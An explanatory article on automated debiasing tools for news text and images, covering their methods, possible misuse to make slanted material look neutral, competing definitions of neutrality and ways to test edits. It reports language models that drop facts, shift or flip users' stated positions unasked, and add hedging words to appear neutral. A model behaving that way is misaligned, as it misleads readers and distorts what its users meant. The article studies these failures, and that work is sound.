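# AI-edited content that seems neutral: why readers trust it, how debiasing tools can be misused, and what safeguards exist

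## How automated tools edit text and images towards neutrality

A debiasing tool is software that edits text, or selects, replaces or generates images, to reduce slant, which is a consistent tilt towards one side of a contested question. Slant can come from the wording, the framing, what the writer left out, or the picture next to the text. Early tools worked on one sentence at a time. Current ones rewrite whole articles, and anyone can use them. For example, UnBias-Plus, a free tool that the Vector Institute (2026) in Toronto released in June, takes up to 750 words in a browser, marks the language it classes as biased and returns a neutral version.

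The sentence "Politician has been exposed as anti-science" presents the charge as true. Replacing "exposed" with "described" makes it report only that somebody made the charge. Bernard, Pleimling and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Political Bias Identification and Neutralization*, entered both versions into a program that matches news pictures to text. The program returned a rather generic picture from its climate change category for "exposed" and a different picture, from its minimum wage category, for "described". Both pictures came from right-leaning sources. Although the edit made the sentence milder, Bernard and colleagues found it unclear how either picture related to science or which way it leaned.

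Readers who see only the edited page, with its calm wording and a picture that a machine picked for its neutrality, may trust it more than the tool's measured performance justifies (overtrust). Someone who counts on this trust may deliberately use the tool to make slanted material look neutral (laundering) or to search for pictures more slanted than the original.

### Replacing the loaded word

Several current tools build on *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019), which Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues presented at an AI conference in 2020. They took their idea of neutrality from Wikipedia, whose neutral point of view (NPOV) policy tells editors, among other things, to avoid stating opinions as facts. Wikipedia keeps every old version of its articles, so it has a long record of sentences before and after neutrality edits.

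Pryzant and colleagues built the Wiki Neutrality Corpus from 423,823 Wikipedia revisions, made from 2004 to 2019, that editors had justified by the site's neutral point of view policy. They discarded revisions that touched more than one sentence, changed more than half of the words or only fixed spelling, which left about 180,000 sentence pairs. In a sample of 500 pairs that they labelled by hand, 58% of the edits concerned framing (a game "pilfered from" another became "based on" it), 25% concerned how believable a claim sounds ("revealing" a conspiracy became "alleging" one), and 12% concerned assumptions about groups of people ("mankind" became "humanity"). The rest was noise. Newcomers made only 15% of the neutrality edits, compared with 34% of all edits, so a model trained on the corpus mostly learns the judgement of experienced editors.

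The better known of their two systems works in two steps, detection and then editing. A language model called BERT reads the sentence and gives each word a probability *p* of being loaded. In training, a word counts as loaded if the Wikipedia editor changed or deleted it. A second network then writes the sentence out again, working from a list of numbers *h* that represents each word in its context. The detector steers this second network by changing the list:

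*h′* = *h* + *p* · *v*

Here *v* is a single vector, learned in training and used for every word. When *p* is near 0, the word's numbers barely change and the network tends to copy the word. When *p* is near 1, the system adds almost all of *v* to those numbers, which marks the word to be replaced or dropped. The system changed "exposed" to "described" in the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician".

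Because the system detects biased words in a separate step, a person can overrule it and choose which words to change. In one demonstration, the input was a headline about the Republican politician Paul Ryan, who "desperately searches for a new focus amid Russia scandal". When "desperately" was selected, the system deleted it and kept "scandal"; when "scandal" was selected, it deleted that word and kept "desperately". Pryzant and colleagues sensibly offer this control as a way for people to correct the system, but it would also let a user soften only the words that hurt one side. Their other system, which detects and edits in a single step, writes more fluently and keeps more of the meaning but lacks this control.

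Both systems were trained only on single-word edits, which make up about a quarter of the corpus and are probably the easiest quarter. They also can't check facts. If an inquiry has established that a politician took bribes, "exposed" is the right word, and "described" makes a finding sound like a rumour. Pryzant and colleagues proposed adding fact-checking so that a later system could check whether a presupposition is true.

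### Rewriting on instruction

A large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can write or rewrite it on instruction, needs no sentence pairs. The user describes the edit in a prompt, and the model can restructure a whole paragraph. Boring Report, an early consumer product, used OpenAI's software to summarize news articles in flat language. It told Fortune (2023) that it claimed to remove only "sensationalist language", not bias, and that humans did not check the summaries before publication.

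When an LLM does the editing, the prompt largely determines what counts as neutral. In *Neutralizing the Narrative*, Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, score paragraphs of crime news from 0 (negligible bias) to 2 (extreme bias) and rewrite those that scored 1 or 2. They tried three prompts. The mildest covered only the journalist's own language. A stronger one also covered quotations and other outside material, and the strongest asked for more neutral and abstract wording. They instructed the model to replace biased quotations with paraphrases that left out the biased language, rather than alter the quoted words.

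This rule prevents the tool from misquoting people, but it can also hide what they said. If a police chief calls protesters animals, a reader of the edited version may learn only that the chief criticized them. Kuo and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that such tools are for people who are sensitive to biased language, whatever its source. That defence would not apply to a newsroom that bought the tool for its general readership.

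In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) gave OpenAI's o3-mini ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from the left-leaning US outlet MSNBC. Changing one part of the prompt produced a very different kind of edit. One prompt allowed only milder synonyms, so Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became "criticism" and a "license to discriminate" became a "permission". The other allowed rephrasing and asked for a text that "aligns with a conservative communication style". In that version, the order was "viewed as permitting discrimination", and the subheading gave the policy's stated purpose, to "simplify hiring regulations", separately from its alleged effect. The rephrased text is calmer, but it also turns the columnist's claim into somebody's opinion to suit one group of readers. Feroz and Kunst call both edits debiasing, so a customer cannot tell from that word alone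 which one a product performs.

UnBias-Plus explains its edits in more detail than these earlier tools. For *UnBias-Plus*, Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two fairly small open models from the Qwen3 family to return a structured analysis of a text. The output gives each biased phrase's exact position, type of bias and severity score, along with an explanation and a replacement, followed by a full rewrite of the text. In the Vector Institute's own medical example, the tool might suggest "patient declined medication" in place of "noncompliant patient refused medication". Radwan and colleagues want people to use it as a review assistant rather than as "a final authority on neutrality or fairness", because the same phrase can read differently in another community. But the free browser version gives every user a finished rewrite and doesn't require them to read the explanations.

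*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) combines both generations of method in a public demo built for automated journalism. The demo writes a news article about a Reddit discussion and highlights the sentences that a classifier flags as biased. When the user presses "Neutralise Bias", a small model trained on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus rewrites those sentences, and a GPT model takes over where the small one changes too little. A "Replace Bias" button puts the new sentences into the article. The user can also export a report that Ghosh and colleagues call "audit-ready", with the flagged sentences, the confidence scores and the rewrites. The report is a useful log, but its scores come from the system's own classifiers, so they give a sceptical reader no independent evidence that the article is neutral. An outside check would be useful, since *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) found that LLMs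 applying Wikipedia's neutrality policy also make many changes that Wikipedia's editors did not.

### Scoring and replacing pictures

Tools that edit images towards neutrality start with a bias scorer, a model that gives each image a numerical score for slant. For *Predicting the Politics of an Image Using Webly Supervised Data*, Thomas and Kovashka (2019) collected over one million images, with their articles, from left- and right-leaning news sources. Their model first learned from the images and article text together, then learned to predict political leaning from the image alone.

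The more recent *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025) uses generative models to make comparable versions of a picture, for instance with and without a smile, and estimates how strongly an outlet prefers flattering or unflattering images of a given politician. By this measure, the *Daily Mail* and Fox News had the strongest Republican-leaning slant, and the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* had the strongest Democratic-leaning one. The method only measures slant, but the same kind of generator could be used to add or remove a politician's smile in published images.

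Bernard and colleagues went from scoring to replacing, and their design covers both halves of a news item. It has four modules:

- A word detector, taken from Pryzant and colleagues, finds the loaded words in the article.
- A second language model hides those words and predicts neutral ones for the gaps, with the article's picture as extra context.
- An alignment model places texts and pictures in one shared space by topic and by slant, so that a neutral sentence should land near neutral pictures on the same subject. The nearest picture becomes the replacement.
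- An image scorer rates any new picture from -1 (left) to 1 (right).

The scores behind this scale are for news sources, not individual pictures. Bernard and colleagues took them from the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check. When the site had no score for an outlet, they assigned one based on the outlet's wording, sourcing and choice of stories. A plain photograph of a courthouse would therefore count as right-wing if it came from a right-wing site. They also note that if the people who assign the scores lean slightly left, the replacement pictures may lean left too.

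This is a prototype that four students built for a university class. They ran out of time to join the modules, so they typed in the two "anti-science" sentences by hand. They trained the word detector with at most one pass through its data. They report no accuracy figures for the image scorer and no results from human evaluation, though they drafted a form for one. In one test sentence about a soldier leaving the forces, the text module replaced "discharged" with "graduate". The project is good evidence of how someone would build such a tool, but it provides very little evidence of how well a finished one would work.

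In their discussion of ethics, Bernard and colleagues warn against exploiting weaknesses in the model to use it as a "veneer for neutrality" over content that is still slanted. They add that someone could use it to find more biased pictures, because nothing in the design limits the slant of what it retrieves. This would require little change, since a scorer that can rank pictures by how close they are to 0 can also rank them by how close they are to 1. They did not test either misuse. In an article about human rights abuse, a picture of distressed people may be accurate, and Bernard and colleagues also ask whether a tool should replace it with one of people in a similar situation who look calm.

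### Tone, balance, accuracy and trust

That last case sets a neutral tone against factual accuracy, and discussions of debiasing often run the two together, along with balanced coverage and reader trust. Tone is a matter of the words and pictures, and balance of which sides get a hearing. Accuracy depends on the facts, and trust on the reader. Suppose a city council votes 5 to 4 to close a homeless shelter. The majority points to the cost, and the minority to the danger for people who will sleep outside. Each of these invented reports has one of the four qualities and lacks the other three:

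| The report has only | Text | Its reader |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | "The council voted 9 to 0 to close the shelter, citing its cost." | watched the vote and rejects the report |
| Balanced coverage | "Misers on the council moan about the cost, bleeding hearts about the danger. The vote was 9 to 0." | watched the vote and rejects the report |
| Factual accuracy | "Five heartless councillors outvoted four and shut the shelter." | sees "heartless" and doubts the rest |
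| Reader trust | "Heartless council votes 9 to 0 to shut shelter." | dislikes the council and believes it |

Most of the tools above work on tone. The Vector Institute states that UnBias-Plus "does not verify factual accuracy", and Boring Report planned to tackle bias only later, by merging articles from several publications. AutoJourn does work on balance. In a step separate from its sentence editing, it summarizes the arguments for and against and merges them, representing both equally. An equal split misrepresents the discussion if nine in ten commenters agree or if the evidence is all on one side.

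Removing a loaded word can also remove a fact. For *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing* (2024), Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues worked with experienced news editors on a checklist that grades bias, facts, context, grammar and the author's style separately. In one test sentence, most state and local officials had "blind-sided" the Trump administration by opting to take refugees. GPT-4 rewrote this to say that they had "chosen to accept refugees", which removed the loaded word but also the information that the administration had not expected the decision. Schlicht and colleagues classed this as a change of both facts and context.

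An edit that makes a headline seem less biased does not always make readers trust it more. When Feroz and Kunst showed 100 conservative raters the original and the synonym version of each headline side by side, the raters found the synonym version slightly less biased against conservatives (59.4 against 63.1 on a scale to 100). Yet among 176 Republicans who saw only one version of each headline, the synonyms made no measurable difference to trust. The rephrased headlines raised conservatives' trust by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, but separate raters saw an added, missing or altered factual claim in 38.1% of their judgements of these headlines, against 24.0% for the synonyms. A publisher who chose between the two edits by reader trust alone would therefore have picked the one that raters more often thought had changed the factual claims. These are impressions of ten opinion headlines,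 and nobody checked the claims against the facts.

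## Choosing a definition of neutrality that can be tested

Nobody can tell that publisher which of the two edits is more neutral without first defining "neutral." Governments have the same problem. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, pointed out in his essay *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration had demanded AI "free from ideological bias" without explaining how to define or measure that bias.

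The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure (everyone gets the same treatment), of aim (nobody intends to favour a side) and of effect (no side ends up better off). According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he argued that the three cannot all hold at once and gave up on neutrality of effect. The same conflict arises with debiasing tools. Suppose that councillors who want to close a homeless shelter argue from budget figures, while their opponents describe a man who froze to death. A tool that tones down all emotional language applies the same rule to both sides, and its maker may not favour either, but the edit weakens the opponents' case far more.

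Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no system can be fully neutral, because a position halfway between left and right is itself political and doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They think neutrality is still worth approximating, since it comes in degrees, and they compare eight ways to do so. For instance, a model can refuse a political question, which is fair to both sides but doesn't help the person who asked. It can instead present every reasonable view, which tells the user more but takes longer to read and may make a weak position look as credible as a strong one.

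Such choices can change the verdict on a single model. In 2026 the Washington Post reported that GPT-5.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to political questions. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test and got a similar figure. The share fell to 62.0% when its author removed the Post's limit of 30 words per answer, then to 34.0% without the rest of the Post's instructions, and finally to 15.8% without questions that paired a party with a fringe position, such as conquering territory for resources. By the Post's standard, which was whether an answer gave arguments from both sides, GPT-5.5 now looked fairly neutral. But an answer can present both sides and still favour one, and when the author had newer AI models judge the overall lean of GPT-5.5's answers, 67.4% came out at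 least somewhat left of centre.

A text could be defined as neutral if it follows a rulebook, if it scores zero on a left-right scale, if its readers see no slant in it, or if people on both sides of the issue approve of it. Any of these definitions would settle what counts as neutral before testing begins.

### Following a rulebook

Anyone who trains a tool on Wikipedia's edits has already adopted the site's neutral point of view policy as a rulebook. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) audited the two encyclopedias by having LLMs judge the neutrality of their articles against a similar set of eight rules. These rules include presenting all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, separating facts from opinions, and not exaggerating fringe views.

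Including a definition of neutrality in the prompt may affect an LLM's labels less than hoped. When the researchers deleted the definition and repeated the assessments on 100 pairs of articles, 86.25% of the labels stayed the same. The models may have learned similar rules in training, or they may apply their own standard of neutrality whatever the prompt contains. An auditor who uses an LLM as a judge should also check how much the labels change when the definition is removed.

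Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, built a more detailed rulebook from interviews with experts in fields such as journalism, law and intelligence analysis. The rulebook is a flowchart that starts with the user's request, because the same answer can be neutral for one request and slanted for another. If the user asks for an argument for one side, writing it counts as neutral and refusing counts as a failure. If the user asks what a government should do, the answer must present the positions without steering the user toward one. If the question contains a false premise, the answer must correct it. The rules also forbid false equivalence, or treating a claim with weak evidence as equal to one with strong evidence. A debiasing tool would similarly need to identify the type of text first, since an opinion column and a news report call for different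 edits.

Two experts separately applied the flowchart to about 160 answers. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An automated judge, which the team had tuned on other answers, matched the experts' final verdicts with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean no errors. The experts agreed less on which way the slanted answers leaned, with an alpha of 0.65, just under the team's minimum of 0.67.

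A company can test a product against a rulebook at scale, but high agreement between the people applying the rulebook only shows that its rules are clear. They could agree perfectly even if the rulebook favoured one party. Goldfarb and colleagues do not claim that their definition is the best, and they leave open whether an equally qualified panel would have set a different standard.

### Scoring zero on a left-right scale

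A builder can define a text or picture as neutral if a bias scorer gives it a 0, as in Bernard and colleagues' image tool. This takes little work and gives the builder a number to track for every item. But a score of 0 then becomes the tool's neutral point, the position on an issue that the tool leaves unchanged and pulls other content towards, and somebody has to justify that position.

What counts as neutral also depends on the scorer. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs often classed neutral articles as left-leaning. The models' accuracy was only 19.2% on far-left content and 2.0% on far-right content. A tool that relied on such a scorer would push some neutral articles to the right and leave most far-right ones unchanged.

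Scoring articles on a single scale also assumes that every dispute divides people in the same way. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of Americans for their positions on four issues each, and a majority gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers. Views on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the main left-right divide. A score of 0 is therefore weak evidence that an article on the death penalty is fair to the people who disagree about it.

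### No slant that users perceive

Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, let the public decide what counts as neutral. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), they put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) counts 180,126 assessments. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer explained that raters saw two answers at a time and said which was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then in which direction.

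*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. On a scale where negative numbers mean a tilt towards the Democrats, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to neutral, with an average of -0.02, while OpenAI's o3 scored -0.17. Yet users saw a Democratic slant in Gemini's answers on six topics and a Republican slant on three. A model can therefore be neutral on average and still be slanted on almost a third of its topics.

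Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then instructed the models to be neutral. Users, particularly Republicans, thought the new answers were less left-leaning. Users also found them better and more trustworthy, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. One of the original answers, from an Alibaba model, supported abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, and left out victims' families and deterrence. A Google model's answer under the neutral instruction included strong arguments from both sides and the fact that the states remain divided.

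The neutral answers also contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful", and this hedging appears to explain much of the drop in perceived slant. This is a concern for buyers, because a tool can add such words without adding the missing argument. The definition is also expensive to apply, because a company would have to keep paying for surveys. The models could write more neutral answers when asked, but they could not judge slant as the human raters did.

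When the three repeated the survey with models from late summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to the answers that raters had scored as unslanted. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers that leaned their own way more highly than the other party did, but people apparently want something other than agreement with their views when a chatbot discusses politics.

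### Approval from both sides

An answer with no perceived slant can still be bad. A refusal, for example, may favor neither side, but it helps nobody. Stray and colleagues therefore count how many people on each side of an issue would approve of a response, and look for one that gets as much approval as possible from both sides.

For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the average approval on each side, from 0 to 1. Take all possible responses and discard any that another response beats, meaning that the other has higher approval on one side and at least equal approval on the other. The responses that remain form the Pareto frontier, *F*(*x*). Along it, more approval from one side always costs some from the other. The neutral response, *y*\*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

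*y*\* = arg min | *s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*) |, for *y* in *F*(*x*)

Stray and colleagues call this the point of maximum equal approval. If the frontier has no breaks and each side has some response that it likes better than the other side does, the frontier crosses the line of equal approval exactly once, and the gap there is zero. In practice a tester has only a handful of responses and takes the closest. Here are four invented ones:

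| Response | Approval, side 1 | Approval, side 2 | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Q | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| R | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | No, Q beats it |
| S | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.38 | Yes |

Both sides approve of R equally, but both approve of Q more, so R is eliminated. Of the three that remain, Q has by far the smallest gap, so it is the neutral response. A tester who looked only for equality would have chosen R. The result also depends on which responses the tester collected. If nobody had written Q, R would have been on the frontier and been the neutral response.

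To see how close real answers come, Stray and colleagues built a dataset called PARETO. It has ten questions on each of 20 US policy issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They took almost all the questions from Reddit posts, which ranged from neutral to strongly partisan in either direction. Five models answered every question in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side, then condensed the two into a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing remark on the trade-offs.

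The 7,434 participants each gave their own position on four issues, read one answer per issue without knowing where it came from, and rated seven statements about it, which made 208,152 ratings in all. These are the average results for the statement "I approve of this AI response":

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it was the neutral response |
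|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

Four of the five defaults were more popular with liberals. Grok is a real case of response R. It looks even-handed because its average gap is small, but some other answer beat it on 19 of the 20 issues. It also had large gaps on individual issues, favouring the liberal side on abortion and the conservative side on deportation. The balanced answer did far better. This result was not guaranteed, because one side might have trusted AI less or found its own paragraph weak.

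Balancing an answer lowered approval surprisingly little. Conservatives' approval fell from 0.74 for an answer that took their side to 0.68 for the balanced one, and liberals' fell from 0.75 to 0.69. Agreement that the answer was fair fell by no more than 2% on average. Approval dropped much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funds to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to the other side appearing at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

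Answers of all kinds, especially the defaults, also did worse when the question was politically or emotionally charged. A debiasing tool constantly handles charged text, so it may do worse than these averages suggest.

### When a text only looks neutral

Perceived slant and approval both depend on readers' opinions of a text, and readers can like the tone of a text that has its facts wrong. Stray and colleagues had an OpenAI model sort the reasons participants gave for liking an answer. Among those who liked a balanced answer, 88% praised qualities such as its respectful, neutral tone, 13% its accuracy and 3% its evidence. Earlier research on news found that readers' ratings of fairness, accuracy and completeness rise and fall together, and the PARETO ratings did too. Stray and colleagues take this as a sign that they measured one stable attitude. It may equally mean that readers who like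 the tone give the text credit for accuracy that nobody has checked.

Omissions are even harder to catch. Someone who reads only GPT-4's edit of the refugee sentence can't know what it left out, and may well approve of the calm wording. Hall accepts the general point, and told Harrison that what users see as neutral may differ from what is correct. His example of misplaced balance is from February 2024, when Google's Gemini gave no definite answer when asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more.

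The main reply is that questions of value have no factually correct answer. Even if evidence shows whether executions deter murderers, it cannot settle whether the state should execute anyone. Stray and colleagues chose their 20 issues for this reason. They also reject the seemingly more objective standard that a neutral AI should leave people's opinions unchanged, because such a system would have to hide the facts most likely to change someone's mind. They expect the need for approval from both sides to discourage errors, since people will object to misleading arguments from their opponents and to weak versions of their own.

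This is plausible for arguments that each side knows well. But Stray and colleagues leave testing it to future work, and it gives no protection when both sides share a mistake or when neither knows about the missing fact. Their proposal for deciding who counts as a side makes the problem worse. With room for *k* sides in a population of *n*, any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people would get a place, so with four places, a false belief held by a quarter of the public would get its own paragraph. They argue that suppressing a view with that much support is likely to be a bad idea, which is easier to accept for opinions on taxation than for claims about what a vaccine does.

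Critics of formal equality also object that treating unequal sides equally can preserve the stronger side's advantage. Stray and colleagues answer that their rule gives a small group's approval as much weight as a large group's, and that people often disagree about which side holds the power. They acknowledge that unequal weights may sometimes be right.

### Matching the definition to the job

News reports mix facts with values, so a rulebook works best for a newsroom editing its reports. Rules on attribution, proportion and false equivalence cover substance as well as tone, and an editor can name the rule that a bad edit broke. A left-right score suits a builder who has to watch thousands of edits, provided they compare each text's scores before and after editing. If the scorer's zero point is off by the same amount both times, the error cancels out.

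Perceived slant is the right measure for a company that wants to know how its product comes across to customers, but it cannot support an advertisement that calls the product unbiased. Approval from both sides suits explainers, voter guides and other summaries of disputes over values, as long as somebody checks the facts first. In the formula, this means removing every candidate that has a factual error or a serious omission before calculating the frontier. If Q's approval depended on an invented statistic, Q would be removed and R, which is accurate but less popular with both sides, would be the neutral response.

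## Testing whether an edit removes slant or adds it

A tester must compare each edit with its original to rule out edits with factual errors or serious omissions. The tester also needs texts from both sides of an issue, because a tool that softens only one side's arguments can look harmless when tested only on the other side's.

### A before-and-after test

Researchers have mostly tested one kind of damage at a time, but their methods fit together into a single procedure:

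1. Collect pairs of texts that argue opposite sides of an issue in the same format and with similar force, such as two letters to a newspaper about closing a homeless shelter. Cover many issues, because a tool may lean one way on gun control and another way on taxes. Add some texts that need no edit, including a few whose harsh words are accurate.
2. Run the tool on every text several times, with the settings that its users will have.
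3. Ask people who don't know which version is the edit to rate the position of each version, and calculate how far the edit moved it.
4. List the facts in the original, including who said what. Mark each one as kept, changed or missing, then look for facts that the tool added.
5. Ask an editor to make the smallest edit that would remove the slant, and count how many of the tool's changes go beyond it.

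The third step gives the directional edit bias, which is the average shift in a text's position after a tool has edited it. Suppose that 0 means firmly against closing the shelter and 1 means firmly in favour. Three invented tools edit the same two letters:

| Tool | Letter against closing | Letter in favour | Average shift | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
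| B | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.00 | None |

A and C have the same directional edit bias, although A brings the letters closer together and C moves them farther apart. The tester should therefore report the shift for each side as well as the average. B moves the opponents' letter three times as far as the supporters', even though it looks like debiasing because it softens both.

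Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, describe this kind of edit with a simple formula. If a text starts at position *x* and ends at *y*, then

*y* = *m* · *x* + (1 − *m*) · *ν*

Here *ν* is the tool's neutral point and *m*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the original position keeps. B narrows the gap between the letters from 0.60 to 0.40, so *m* is 2/3, and putting either letter into the formula gives *ν* = 0.65. A letter at 0.65 mildly favours closing the shelter. B would leave that letter's position unchanged and move every other letter towards it.

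Whether a change counts as a failure depends on what the tool is advertised to do. A debiasing tool may reasonably soften both letters equally, as A does, but a writing assistant sold only for polishing prose should leave both positions unchanged.

### Finding the biased sentence

Many tools look for slant before they edit, so they leave in any slanted sentence they miss and may damage a neutral one they flag. *Seeing Like an AI*, a University of Michigan study, tested this step on 300 sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. Wikipedia editors had judged half of them biased, and the other half were editors' neutral rewrites. Three LLMs (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium) labelled each sentence as biased or neutral. The prompts defined neutrality in varying detail, up to the full Wikipedia guidelines with a description of the types of biased language, and the researchers tried each version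 with and without ten labelled examples.

The best combination of model and prompt was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choice of prompt made no significant difference for any of the models. Without examples, GPT-3.5 labelled 83% of the sentences as biased, while Mistral-Medium too often labelled them neutral. If two newsrooms had applied the same policy, one using each model, they would have ended up with different standards.

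The models relied heavily on strongly subjective words when flagging sentences. They flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement called Barack Obama a hypocrite over armed guards in schools. GPT-4's output described "hypocrite" as an opinion stated as a fact, but the sentence reported only that the advertisement used the word. A tool that acted on this label would have removed an accurate report of an insult.

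The newest of the three models was a January 2024 version of GPT-4, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. The task is also hard for people. In an earlier experiment, crowdworkers identified the biased word in a Wikipedia edit only 37% of the time. The answer key isn't perfect either, because a sentence counted as neutral once an editor had finished with it, even if some slant remained. One editor left in the word "gimmick", which GPT-4 later removed.

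Kuo and colleagues report a much better result for GPT-4o mini, which gave the same bias score as most of their human annotators for 92.5% of paragraphs. Their task was narrower, since they prompted the model to look only for racial bias in crime news. Such bias is also rare, which makes agreement easier. The model found it in only about 2% of the paragraphs in their collection, and a program that always answered "no bias" would have matched the annotators most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.72. The annotators also saw the model's score and reasons before giving their own, which may have drawn them towards its answer.

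### Unnecessary rewriting

Recall measures how much of the slant a tool catches, and precision measures how much of the text it changes needed changing. Suppose an editor removes 10 words from an article, and a model removes 8 of those words and 12 others. The model's recall is 80%, because it removed 8 of the 10 words that the editor removed. Its precision is 40%, because the editor removed only 8 of the 20 words that the model did.

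GPT-4 came close to these figures in *Seeing Like an AI*. The researchers had it neutralize each of 200 biased sentences under four sets of instructions. On average, its recall was 79% and its precision 37%. It added or removed 13.9 words per sentence, compared with 3.8 for the Wikipedia editors. The editors mostly deleted words, whereas GPT-4 added more than it deleted. This makes extra work for a newsroom, which has to check whether the added words are true.

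Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary helped a little. With the simplest prompt, this instruction raised precision from 37% to 47% but lowered recall from 77% to 67%. When the researchers left out the instruction and had GPT-4 criticize each sentence before rewriting it, recall rose to 89% and precision fell to 29%. A buyer who adjusts such a setting to catch more slant also gets more needless rewriting, and vice versa.

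Some of GPT-4's extra changes were plainly bad. Where an editor had revised the description of a photographer as "noted", one of GPT-4's versions replaced the word with a long phrase that broke the neutrality policy just as much. Other changes were improvements. An article said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, and the Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which sounds even more certain. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another. Both would lower its precision because they differ from the editor's choice. Testers can use precision to see how many changes to examine, and a second editor should then decide which were mistakes.

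The researchers showed 147 American crowdworkers pairs of rewrites, one by GPT-4 and one by a Wikipedia editor, without saying which was which. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's more heavily edited version as more neutral in 70% of the comparisons and as more fluent in 61%. The preference also held in a pilot test that allowed ties, though 21% of the answers were ties.

The researchers suspect that GPT-4's improvements to grammar and style swayed these judgements, which seems likely. In one case the editor had only deleted "unfortunately", while GPT-4 had reworked much of the sentence. The crowdworkers also thought that human and GPT-4 edits removed information unrelated to neutrality about equally often, in roughly 40% of cases, even though GPT-4 generally deleted more than twice as many words. Their approval is good evidence that the public finds such edits neutral, but a publisher can't tell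 from it whether the tool kept to its task.

### Shifts in position

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured which side gained from edits by nine LLMs, something word counts can't show. They tested eight open models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, and OpenAI's proprietary gpt-5.6-luna. The human texts they used covered 13 topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy, atheism and Donald Trump. The models turned one-sentence arguments into social media posts and improved posts that people had written on Twitter. Their instructions included "keeping the user's voice and meaning" but didn't ask them to reduce slant, so any consistent shift came from the models.

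Five classifiers together scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with labelled human texts. One feminist had written that trying to make the world better for everyone "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 changed this to "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.704 to 0.965. Tsirtsis and colleagues averaged these changes in score over texts from both sides, using a statistical model that accounted for repeated edits of the same text.

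One of the Gemma models shifted the Twitter posts significantly on all six topics, against atheism and in favour of the other five. The other models showed broadly similar patterns on both kinds of text, including a shift in favour of gun control, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear bias.

These averages leave out edits that switched sides completely, on the grounds that few users would publish them. A publisher who edits thousands of texts unattended has no such protection. The table gives the share of texts on each side that the classifiers placed on the opposite side after editing:

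| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against → in favour | Gemma 3 12B, in favour → against | gpt-5.6-luna, against → in favour | gpt-5.6-luna, in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
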